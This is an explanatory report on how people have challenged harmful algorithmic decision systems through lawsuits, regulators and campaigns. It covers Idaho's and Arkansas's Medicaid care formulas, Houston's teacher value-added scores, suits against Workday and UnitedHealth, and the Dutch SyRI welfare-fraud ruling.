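# How affected communities have successfully contested algorithmic systems and why it matters

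## What it means to contest an automated system

Governments and companies use software to make, or help make, many decisions about people, such as how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, what grade a school-leaver gets, and which drivers a ride-hailing platform suspends for suspected fraud. Some of these decisions are wrong, and some systems treat whole groups unfairly. Over roughly the past fifteen years, the people affected have sued, gone on strike, protested and complained to regulators. In several cases they have forced the body responsible to drop a system, change it or pay for the harm. Their disputes are the best evidence available on whether people can reverse an automated decision that harms them, and what that takes.

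An algorithmic system is a rule, formula or trained model, together with the staff and procedures around it, that makes or shapes decisions about people. A spreadsheet formula that sets a benefit counts as much as a neural network, and some of the most damaging systems have run on simple arithmetic. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana et al., 2024), a study of campaigns against harmful systems, likewise includes hand-coded rules alongside machine learning. The definition covers staff and procedures because the harm often arises there. A sound formula still does damage if the letter announcing its result gives no reasons, or if the caseworker who spots an error has no authority to override it.

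The operator uses a system to make decisions and can stop using it. The developer builds the system and may sell it to many operators. One company can be both, but when they are separate, each can say the other is responsible. When job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers, the company argued that it only supplied a tool and made no hiring decisions. The court rejected that argument, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*.

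The affected community is everyone whose life changes because of a system's decisions, including people who do not use the system and the many who do not know about it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues point out in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023) that an applicant rejected by screening software may never learn that software was involved. People who do not know that they share a problem cannot organise around it.

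Contesting an automated system means explicitly demanding that those responsible for it explain, remedy, change or withdraw it. Quiet evasion is not contestation. Johnson and colleagues mention that when Amazon introduced AI-powered cameras to watch its drivers, some drivers covered the cameras with stickers. They stopped the recording but demanded nothing of Amazon. Consultation that an operator runs for itself is not contestation either, because the operator picks the questions and can ignore the replies. According to Pi and colleagues, people increasingly turn to open challenge when consultation has failed or was never offered. The boundary is not always sharp. For example, drivers who cover the cameras and then send their manager a letter explaining why have begun to contest the system.

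### Answering to a forum

Research on these disputes borrows heavily from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on European Union institutions by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to check whether a given official was subject to it. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, ombudsman, auditor or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

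Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but they can be very effective at winning redress, partly because a parliament can put pressure on the minister responsible.

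In a hypothetical case, a city pays a rent supplement of €600 a month, minus 30 per cent of any monthly income above €1,000. Mrs Lind earns €1,000 a month, but in March her employer also pays her €1,200 in back pay. The city's formula, which it bought from a software firm, treats a claimant's highest monthly income in the quarter as their normal income. It therefore puts hers at €2,200 and cuts her supplement by €360, to €240. The letter she receives gives only the new amount.

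Publishing the formula on the city's website is transparency, which helps but doesn't oblige anyone to justify anything. Inviting claimants to a workshop on next year's formula is consultation. Accountability begins when Mrs Lind appeals to a tribunal that can summon the city and make it explain how it arrived at €240. The tribunal asks why one unusual month should stand for a whole quarter, hears no good reason, and orders the city to restore the €600 and repay what it withheld. Each step depends on the one before. The tribunal cannot question a formula it cannot see, and if it could only make recommendations, someone else, perhaps a newspaper or the city's elected council, would have to press the city to comply.

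Bovens also described the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what to a decision. In Mrs Lind's case, the city could blame the software firm, the firm could blame the settings the city chose, and the caseworker could blame the computer. The opposite problem, many eyes, arises because a public body answers to several forums with different standards. An auditor might praise a formula for saving money, while a court might find it unlawful.

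The model does not explain why a forum would keep asking questions, and a regulator with ample powers may do nothing. Metcalf and colleagues therefore add a third party, the public, to which the forum must answer, chiefly through the courts. Pi and colleagues go further and treat the people who contest a system as a forum. This stretches the concept of a forum, because claimants can question and condemn but few can impose consequences alone. For much the same reason, Bovens left open whether interest groups and clients are full forums. It seems more accurate to describe contestation, in most cases, as an attempt to bring an operator before a forum that has power over it. Strikes are an exception, because strikers impose the consequences themselves.

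### Channels

A channel is a way to challenge an automated system. Eight channels recur, and the named examples below come from the cases that Pi and colleagues collected.

- An internal appeal asks the operator to look again at its own decision, which is cheap but leaves the operator as judge in its own case.
- A court can order an operator to disclose records, pay compensation or stop.
- A regulator can investigate and fine, though its reach may end at the border: Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has largely avoided paying fines from several European authorities.
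- A data access request is a person's legal demand to see the data an organisation holds on them and, in some cases, the logic of automated decisions.
- Collective bargaining or a strike makes the use of a system a condition of work, as Hollywood's writers and actors sought to do with AI.
- Protest and press coverage raise the political or commercial price of keeping a system.
- Legislation binds many operators at once: in May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition, after 26 local organisations had campaigned for it.
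- A company's own staff can object or refuse, as Google employees did over a military contract, Project Maven.

Challengers often combine methods. A data access request seldom settles a dispute, but it can produce evidence for a lawsuit or a news story. When an operator blocks one route, people tend to reframe the complaint and try another. For example, a claimant who cannot obtain a secret formula may stop arguing that the formula is wrong and argue instead that the secrecy is unfair.

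### Legal tools

In the United States, challenges to a system's secrecy rest on due process, the constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair chance to object before the state takes away something such as a benefit or a public job. Challengers must show that people had no real opportunity to dispute the result, but they don't have to prove that the formula is inaccurate. The guarantee binds governments but not most private companies.

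In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and within its powers. The court does not ask whether it would have made the same choice. If the challenge succeeds, the court usually sets the decision aside, but the public body may then lawfully reach the same result again.

A class action lets a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It suits cases about algorithmic systems because one rule can harm thousands of people in the same way, while few lose enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. Claimants in American federal courts must still show standing, which requires a concrete injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a remedy the court can grant. Metcalf and colleagues count this requirement among the main obstacles to suing over algorithms, since the Supreme Court has held that fear of future harm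 or a procedural violation alone is not a sufficient injury.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims the article lists. One of those aims is "the economic well-being of the country", which governments can easily cite to defend systems that search for benefit fraud. Challengers are then left to argue that the intrusion is disproportionate.

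The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers both companies and public bodies. Article 15 gives people the right to find out whether an organisation is processing data about them, to see that data, and to receive information about automated decision-making (Fraunhofer FOKUS, *GDPR Article 15*). Metcalf and colleagues note that American courts, by contrast, have no established template for a claim that demands an explanation of an automated decision.

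Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says exceptions apply if the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. An operator that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The word "solely" gives operators a reason to place an employee somewhere in the process, so disputes are often about whether human review was real or only formal, which courts have had to consider.

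Both articles may soon offer less protection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let organisations refuse abusive access requests or charge for them (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the amendments to four workplace cases that had ended in successful claims or enforcement. They concluded that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute, the purpose for which such requests have proved most useful. An operator could also more easily defend an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it.

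That is a trade-union institute's prediction about a draft, and judges might read the final text more narrowly. The member governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two will then negotiate, and the existing articles apply until they finish.

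### What counts as success

Pi and colleagues sort outcomes into four levels: relief for an individual, change or withdrawal of the system, wider reform, and little or nothing. Individual relief could mean that Mrs Lind gets her money back. Change or withdrawal could mean that the city corrects the formula for every claimant or stops using it. Wider reform could mean that Parliament requires all cities to give reasons with every automated decision, and little or nothing could mean that the city promises a review and carries on as before. Individual relief and system change can each happen without the other. An operator can compensate one claimant and keep the formula, and a company can change its product under public pressure while the people it harmed are still waiting for compensation.

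How fast an operator can withdraw a system depends partly on whether it has another way of making the same decisions ready for use. A city that kept its caseworkers can switch off its formula within days, but a city that dismissed them will be delayed even if it is willing to withdraw the system.

Any claim of success also needs a date. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula behind its care budgets for disabled people but had still not finished in 2026. Anyone who stopped following the case in 2017 would have counted it as a success. Systems also return after withdrawal, under another name, law or operator. An early count can also miss a success. Campaigners in the German state of Hesse spent years opposing a police data-analysis platform before the Federal Constitutional Court struck down its legal basis in 2023.

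The famous cases are a selected sample. Researchers find them through court records, news reports and incident databases, so they mostly see disputes that somebody had the means to pursue and that journalists thought worth covering. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases partly for the amount of public documentation. Operators had abandoned the system in 24 of them, but this does not mean that a challenge has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. Such a count leaves out people who accepted a wrong decision or never knew that software had made it, as well as operators who fixed a fault after one phone call.

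## Lawsuits over care hours, teacher ratings and hiring software in the United States, 2011 to 2026

In July 2011 Idaho changed a spreadsheet formula, and many disabled people's care budgets fell. They sued, and their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a model for lawyers in other states. Care recipients in Arkansas and teachers in Houston won similar cases over the next few years. All three groups sued a government and relied mainly on its failure to explain itself. Later plaintiffs suing private companies have had to find other arguments.

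### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho used the formula in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which states run partly with federal money. The state's programme pays for help at home for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Each year an assessor visited and filled in a form of about six pages. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". Software started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each answer.

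The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman called K.C., whose constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before her other answers changed it again.

A state employee had calculated the amounts by using statistical software to predict people's spending from their assessments and past spending. The plaintiffs' lawyer described this to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023). A formula fitted this way can work for the typical person but fail someone with unusual needs. When the state refitted it, one man's budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. The cut would have ended round-the-clock care for another client, Christie Mathwig, who could not leave her rural home in a wildfire without help.

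Eppink wrote to ask how the state converted assessments into dollar amounts, and its lawyers replied that the method was a "trade secret". Thirteen people sued in 2012. Within weeks a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the system, which was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with calculations in hidden cells.

The data behind the formula were poor. The state started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. The judge put the loss at 66 per cent, which is less than his own figures imply. State officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or hundreds of people, too little. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand, under a procedure the state later abolished,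 they raised 62 per cent of them. People with bad results had the most reason to ask for a review, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole programme, but it made the quality of the appeals process very important.

The plaintiffs first won on the simpler point that the state's letters gave the new budget but not the reason for the reduction, according to a Midpage summary of the 2015 appeal ruling. The appeal court held that people could not prepare a response to an unexplained cut.

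The trial judge then applied the Supreme Court's usual due process test, which weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Recipients stood to lose the care that kept them at home. The risk of error was high, because managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which the state had never defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Hearing officers could not change a budget. Recipients could not use their own assessment booklets as evidence, because the publisher claimed confidentiality. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. Written standards, by comparison, would cost the state little.

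In March 2016 the judge ruled that both the appeals process and the formula violated due process. He found the formula so unreliable that it took away people's benefits arbitrarily. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, and he left that for the parties to negotiate.

Eppink's team paid three experts over $40,000 and put in more than 2,000 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time to reach a settlement. In 2016, the judge ordered the state to pay $400,234 in legal fees under a civil rights law that lets winning plaintiffs recover them. The law makes such cases possible for poor clients, but their lawyers must cover the costs for years and may lose the case.

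The judge approved the settlement in January 2017. Idaho promised a new budget tool, aiming for 2019, and later missed a court deadline of June 2022. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) explains much of the delay. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the replacement assessment before the state chose it. The assessment's private publisher then refused to let recipients see the manual. The court ruled against withholding it in 2023, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025 the judge held the state in contempt for failing to take every reasonable step, while admitting that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the state health department as back at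 "square one" in January 2026.

The court's temporary order has given recipients some protection in the meantime, restoring about $30 million of assistance a year, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises to keep each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011 until the new system is ready. The temporary order has therefore done more for recipients than the promised reform, but it does not protect payments to their care providers. News From The States reported on a bill to cut those payments by $21.8 million, which some lawmakers justified by saying the state had raised them partly for a tool it never launched.

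### Care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled Medicaid recipients and recommended up to eight hours of home care a day. The state then let an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, set the hours. Nurses still interviewed recipients, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of hours.

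The software worked down a list of categories, starting with needs such as intensive therapy or a ventilator. It then checked everyone else against later categories, such as cognitive impairment, and put anyone still unplaced in a group for reduced physical function. Within a category, the tier depended largely on a score for how much help the person needed to move in bed, get up, use the toilet and eat. If, for example, one tier ended at a score of 10 and the next began at 11, two people with almost identical needs could receive different hours of care, and a nurse who noticed could not correct it.

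Most recipients could now get at most five hours of care a day (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019, *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Some people developed bedsores or lay in their own waste. One recipient asked the state to turn the system off and return to human assessment. Johnson and colleagues found that no one in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. The litigation revealed that the software had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly lowered people's hours.

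Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, sued in federal court over the letters that told people about their cuts and in state court over the way the state had adopted the rule. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the cuts. A trial judge struck the rule down in 2018 because the state had not properly told the public about the algorithm when it proposed the change, so he did not have to decide how many hours anyone needed.

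Striking down the rule helped everyone in the programme but did not compensate anyone for care they had already missed. The case was not a class action. Three recipients later settled damages claims for $460,000, while hundreds of others who had lost hours received no compensation. Because the lawyers could not win relief for everyone in court, they also ran a press and public education campaign that put pressure on state politicians.

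In October 2018 the state announced a new assessment tool and planned to bring RUGs back for two months as a stopgap. Officials now said "tiering logic" instead of "algorithm", and they left this logic out of the required public notice. Nurses regained some discretion over hours, and the state protected some of the most severely disabled recipients from cuts. But the new assessment found about 30 per cent of people in the programme ineligible, although neither the eligibility criteria nor their health had changed. After complaints, the legislature ordered a review of the system and its contracts.

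### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS. A value-added model predicts each pupil's test score, largely from earlier scores, and credits or blames the teacher for the difference. In this invented class of four, the pupils do slightly worse than predicted:

| Pupil | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
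|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| B | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| C | 70 | 69 | −1 |
| D | 40 | 36 | −4 |

The average difference is −2.5. Houston divided a teacher's estimate by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to get an index. If the standard error is 1, the index is −2.5, and the teacher falls into the lowest of five categories, which began at −2. If the standard error is 3, the index is about −0.8, and the teacher counts as no different from average. The real model was more complicated because it used several years of results and estimated many teachers' scores together.

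Suppose someone had mixed up pupil D's earlier results with another child's, and the correct prediction was 30. Pupil D has then beaten the prediction by 6 points, and the class average is zero. Correcting this one clerical error moves the teacher from the bottom category to average.

A Houston teacher had no way to find such an error. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's scores.

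The teachers' union sued, and a federal judge ruled on its main claims in May 2017. He rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because a government policy of this kind needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a flawed measure of teaching can meet that standard. But he allowed the due process claim to go to trial, because teachers who could lose their jobs over a score had no meaningful way to check it. In his view, SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district could not then use them to dismiss teachers. He wrote that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", a passage Eppink later quoted to the Senate.

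The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as they could not verify the scores, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

### Why arguments about procedure won

To prove that a system is inaccurate, a challenger usually needs its data and code, which the operator or developer holds. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a circular problem in which a court will not order disclosure until the challenger shows why it matters, and the challenger cannot show that without disclosure. In 21 of the 24 criminal proceedings the paper examines, courts refused to give defendants the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. In one of the exceptions, the defence could point to a flaw in a similar program. Experts had found that flaw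 only because a court in an earlier case had ordered the release of the program's code.

A due process claim lets people challenge a score they cannot check without first proving it wrong. The Houston teachers, for example, complained that they had no way to check their scores. Judges are also used to deciding whether a letter gives reasons or a hearing is fair, but few want to choose between competing statistical experts. People whom Michigan's automated system accused of unemployment fraud also relied on their right to due process. Pi and colleagues advise challengers generally to frame their cases around procedural rights and not only as technical disputes.

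Arguments about accuracy can succeed, but the victory may be narrow. In Washington, DC, lawyers for a teenager challenged a test that had rated him a high risk for violence. Richardson and colleagues report that the lawyers found only two studies validating it, one an unpublished master's thesis and the other more than twenty years old. The judge excluded the test from that case, but other judges in the same court kept using it. In Idaho, errors in the data mattered to the final ruling, but the plaintiffs had already protected their budgets with the argument about the letters.

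Procedural arguments can also fail. Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin court had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose method was secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, partly because he could see his score and check the answers that went into it. The court required future reports to carry a written warning about the score's limits, but such a warning does not help a defendant find out whether his own score is wrong.

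Critics of the procedural strategy object that an agency can adopt the same policy again with a better notice. The Arkansas case partly supports them, since the state's replacement tool removed people from the programme altogether. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program, an American advocacy group, told Richardson and colleagues that disputes over notices leave incorrect decisions in place for people who are too discouraged to appeal. Eppink himself has wondered whether he should have challenged the use of automated decisions as such. He was unsure partly because Idaho's system had raised some people's benefits and sometimes corrected the biases of human staff.

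Requiring an agency to give reasons can still defeat a policy it cannot justify. When disabled people in Oregon sued over sudden cuts in 2017, their lawyers discovered that the state had programmed its assessment tool to cut everyone's hours by 30 per cent. Oregon had no legal justification and knew what had happened in Idaho, so it quickly agreed to restore everyone's hours. The procedural strategy therefore seems strongest against cuts that an agency cannot defend openly, and it offers much less against a legislature that openly votes to spend less on care.

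### Suing private companies

Due process rarely helps against private companies, so people who challenge them need another legal duty. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, used discrimination law. He says employers that used Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

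In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley's case against Workday to continue on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Cen and colleagues list the case as ongoing in 2026.

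The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, under contract law. The patients had belonged to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover for older people. UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. The families say that UnitedHealth let these estimates override doctors and cut off care that patients needed. Press reports put the tool's error rate at about 90 per cent, but no court has confirmed this. The figure comes from denials reversed on appeal, and few patients appeal.

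In 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on the insurance documents, which state that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only guides them. Companies often use this defence to keep a system out of the case, but here the tool's role is the central question, because the families say the company broke its promise that clinicians would decide.

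The families have made progress in getting evidence. In September 2025, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to begin with a search limited to the named patients. On 9 March 2026, a judge granted all or part of the families' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, as Albarazi (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*. But the case is slow. In May 2026, two and a half years after the families sued, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota again moved the deadlines for arguing over whether they can represent other patients, in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

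Decisions are also harder to challenge when the organisation making them uses a vendor's software. American courts protect outsiders to a lawsuit from demands for evidence more than they protect the parties, so a person who sues only the employer or agency may struggle to obtain the developer's records. Mobley avoided this problem by suing Workday, but the employers are now outsiders, and they know what they asked the software to look for and whom they hired.

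It is also harder to show that everyone suffered from the same decision. Two Black homeowners sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it scrutinised Black customers' claims more closely. State Farm admitted using almost two dozen automated tools, but said that individual employees ultimately handled each claim. If the court accepts that, the homeowners may have to sue only for themselves, because the Supreme Court has held that separate decisions by individual staff are not enough by themselves to justify a class action. A vendor with many customers can similarly argue that each one uses its product differently.

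The available remedies also differ. The Houston judge could tell a public body to stop relying on a secret formula, but a private insurer owes its customers only what the law and its contracts require. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs are therefore asking, among other things, for the extra amount people paid for insurance that promised clinicians would make decisions. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes the company's attempt to add a new defence to that claim, based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator.

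## The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI: the 2020 ruling and what followed

Dutch agencies used Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), or SyRI, to search official records for people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour law. Most people whose records went through the system never found out, whereas the American plaintiffs could each point to a decision that had harmed them, such as a smaller care budget or a rejected job application. A coalition of civil society groups sued the state over SyRI in 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling ended SyRI, but Dutch agencies went on profiling residents in similar ways.

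### How SyRI selected people

SyRI ran only when two or more public bodies formed an alliance for a particular project, usually covering one neighbourhood, and asked the minister of social affairs to run the analysis. Municipalities, the employee insurance agency UWV, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax office, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could all take part (The Hague District Court, 2020).

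The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, education, permits and any duty to take a civic integration course. For health insurance, the agencies could share only whether a person was insured. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had said it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

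The agencies sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. Its staff replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the records and ran them through a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator in a person's data, and more points for rarer ones. Anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a "potential hit".

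The government kept the indicators, points and cut-off secret, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model gave 2 points for claiming housing benefit at an address where the claimant was not registered, and 5 points for having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time, with a cut-off of 6. Someone who matched only one pattern would stay below the cut-off, but someone who matched both would score 7 and become a potential hit, even if he had just moved house and repaired old cars as a hobby.

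The Inlichtingenbureau then restored the names of the potential hits and sent their files to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who looked for innocent explanations. Braun's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes a ministry spokesman's fictitious example. A model that did not account for retirement homes might flag all the residents of one for secretly living together, because they shared an address. An analyst would notice the mistake and remove them.

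For those who remained, the minister issued a risk report, a notice that a person or company was worth investigating. No agency could impose a penalty based on the report alone, but the minister could keep it in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

Nobody had to tell people that the register held a report about them. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether there was a report about them, but few would have had a reason to. The state argued that if it revealed what it was looking for, people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

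### Few projects and little proven fraud

Dutch agencies were linking records long before SyRI was written into law. In 2005 they began a project called Waterproof, which used water companies' consumption figures to check benefit claimants' living situations in 65 municipalities. Unusually high use, for example, might suggest that someone who claimed to live alone had a partner at home. After the privacy regulator criticised the project, investigators moved the work into a closed environment they called the "black box", where they also developed risk profiles. That project ended in 2010. Between 2008 and 2014, teams from several agencies carried out 160 joint inspection projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors.

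SyRI gained its own legal basis in January 2014, and a decree in September of that year set out the details. The privacy regulator and the Council of State both objected that the powers were too broad, but parliament passed the change without debate.

Only five projects followed, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. Rotterdam abandoned its first after a month because it lacked capacity. Eindhoven's team struggled with poor data and did half of its investigation without SyRI. Haarlem cancelled its project in 2019, citing a lack of time.

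Sources disagree about whether SyRI produced the results reported for Capelle, a town of 66,000 people near Rotterdam. The ministry told Braun that the project had produced 113 risk reports, 62 of which turned out to involve no violation. It put the benefits stopped or recovered at €496,000, including later savings. But according to *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018), a written exchange between an MP and the state secretary for social affairs, officials had found the 113 files by sharing data under Section 64 of the same law, not by using SyRI. The €496,000 therefore probably came from that work too.

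SyRI generated 137 risk reports in Capelle, which led to 41 addresses. The state secretary, Tamara van Ark, could not reconstruct the full procedure because officials had destroyed the data, as the law required. The project's final report found that SyRI had revealed only what the team had also learned by other means, and that nobody had followed up SyRI's leads. DutchNews.nl (2019) cited a newspaper report that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in the other areas.

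Van Ark also admitted that the Inlichtingenbureau had broken one of the system's main privacy safeguards. It should have destroyed its linked files from Eindhoven and Capelle within four weeks of delivering the results, but kept them almost a year and a half past that deadline.

### The coalition and its campaign

In late 2016, as part of a campaign called Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("suspected from the outset"), campaigners filed a freedom of information request to find out how SyRI worked. The ministry released some documents but withheld the risk model, and the campaigners decided to sue.

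The lead claimant was the NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of human rights lawyers. Two privacy groups, Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First, joined it, along with an association that defends psychotherapy patients' privacy. The claimants also included the National Clients' Council, which represents benefit claimants in talks with the agencies, and two writers with newspaper columns. FNV, the country's trade union federation, joined the case in September 2018. The claimants' lawyer, Anton Ekker, later represented drivers against Uber and Ola.

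The campaign had an effect before the court ruled. In June 2019, residents of Bloemhof and Hillesluis, the two neighbourhoods in Rotterdam's second project, protested alongside a union. The next month the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, cancelled the project because "it went too far". Shortly before the October hearing, Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, wrote to the court in support of the claimants. He argued that SyRI appeared to discriminate against poor people and people from minority backgrounds, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

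The case took just over 22 months, from the summons on 27 March 2018 to the ruling on 5 February 2020. It would probably have failed if it had depended on individual victims. The judges dismissed the writers' claims because neither could show a concrete link between their own lives and SyRI's data processing. The system's secrecy made such a link very hard to prove. The clients' council also dropped out of the case because, as a consultative body, it had no legal power to sue.

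The four remaining organisations did not need to produce anyone whom SyRI had flagged, because Dutch law lets associations and foundations sue to protect the interests named in their articles of association. In an American federal court, the requirement of a concrete injury would have been a serious obstacle. But the Dutch court set lawyers' fees by a fixed scale, so the state had to pay the winners only €3,250.51, less than a hundredth of what Idaho had to pay. Groups that bring a case of this kind in the Netherlands therefore need funding from donors or members, or lawyers willing to work for low fees.

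### The court's reasoning

Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about how seriously. The coalition called it a dragnet that used self-learning software, and the state called it "a simple decision tree" that compared existing facts. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state had not disclosed the model. They assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would allow it.

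The judges then accepted that the state had a legitimate aim. Fraud cost a great deal of public money and weakened support for the welfare system, and fighting it served the country's economic well-being. The coalition objected that SyRI had found almost nothing, but the judges replied that a state need not prove in advance that a measure will be effective, so SyRI's poor results did little to help the coalition.

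The court ruled against the state because the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It did not specify which facts could justify suspicion, how the model worked or how officials had validated it. People with a risk report could hardly defend themselves, and the rest could not check whether the agencies had used their data properly.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state admitted that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Because SyRI used so much data, the judges saw a risk that the model would pick up links to low income or an immigrant background. The analysts' review did not reassure the judges, because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret.

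Finally, no independent party reviewed a SyRI project before it began. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, but no one assessed the effect of combining all the files. The steering group that advised the minister consisted largely of agencies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore its advice.

The judges objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", but they did not forbid secret risk models altogether. A government might therefore keep a model confidential if, for example, an independent body inspected it first. The judge in the Houston teachers' case had made a similar distinction.

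The court refused to order the state to publish its risk models, partly because the coalition could seek them through a separate administrative procedure. It found a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It also did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Most importantly for what followed, it struck down only the provisions on SyRI itself and left in force Section 64, under which officials had found the 113 files in Capelle.

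Campaigners have also challenged welfare scoring in Sweden and at CNAF, the French family benefits fund. The Dutch district court's ruling does not bind judges in either country, but both countries are parties to the same Convention, so challengers there can also argue that someone outside the agency must be able to check a secret risk model.

### Neighbourhood profiling after the ruling

In April 2020 the ministry announced that it would not appeal, saying it wanted to learn from the case and create a new system. SyRI had produced so little that the ministry lost almost nothing by giving it up. Because the ministry did not appeal, no higher court has confirmed the judges' reasoning.

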